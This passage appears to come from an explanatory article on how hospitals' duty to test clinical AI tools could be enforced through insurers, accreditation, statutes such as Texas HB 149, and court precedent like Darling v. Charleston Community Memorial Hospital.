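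Malpractice insurers could do something similar by asking on their application forms whether a hospital tests high-risk AI on its own patients before using it. Even without a new law, a hospital that answered no could face a higher premium, and one that falsely answered yes could lose its cover when a patient sued.

The AI guidance would have more force as part of accreditation. Palmieri and colleagues note that the Joint Commission hasn't added it to its accreditation requirements, which hospitals have to meet to bill public and private insurers, although a hospital can also qualify for Medicare through a state inspection. According to commentary in the National Law Review, the guidance is likely to inform future accreditation. That may take a while, because the Joint Commission has recently been trying to reduce the burden on hospitals. In January 2026 it removed more than 700 requirements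 from its hospital programme.

Some statutes reward compliance with voluntary frameworks. Under Texas's HB 149, a company that discovers its own violation has a defence if it substantially complies with the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework or another recognised framework. It is uncertain whether the Joint Commission's standards would count as one.

Courts can use a voluntary standard without waiting for a legislature, and they have done so with the Joint Commission's. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old lost his broken leg after hospital staff failed to act as the cast cut off his circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider the Joint Commission's standards, along with state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws, as evidence of what the hospital should have done. The jury could still have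 decided that the hospital had acted reasonably.

Palmieri and colleagues expect the AI guidance to have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert without testing it, and a patient whose score stayed low dies. The family's expert could cite the recommendation to test tools on local data, and the treating doctor could cite it to argue that checking the software was the hospital's job. The hospital would reply that the guidance includes the words "when possible" and that it had no statistician. A court might take the hospital's limited resources into account.

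The vague wording therefore helps both sides. A hospital can claim to have complied after doing very little, but a jury that knows the patient died can decide that the hospital could have done more. A hospital would be safer with a specific policy that it has the resources to follow. If it copies a large system's policy but doesn't follow it, a promise to audit every tool each quarter could become evidence against it, as the bylaws did in *Darling*.
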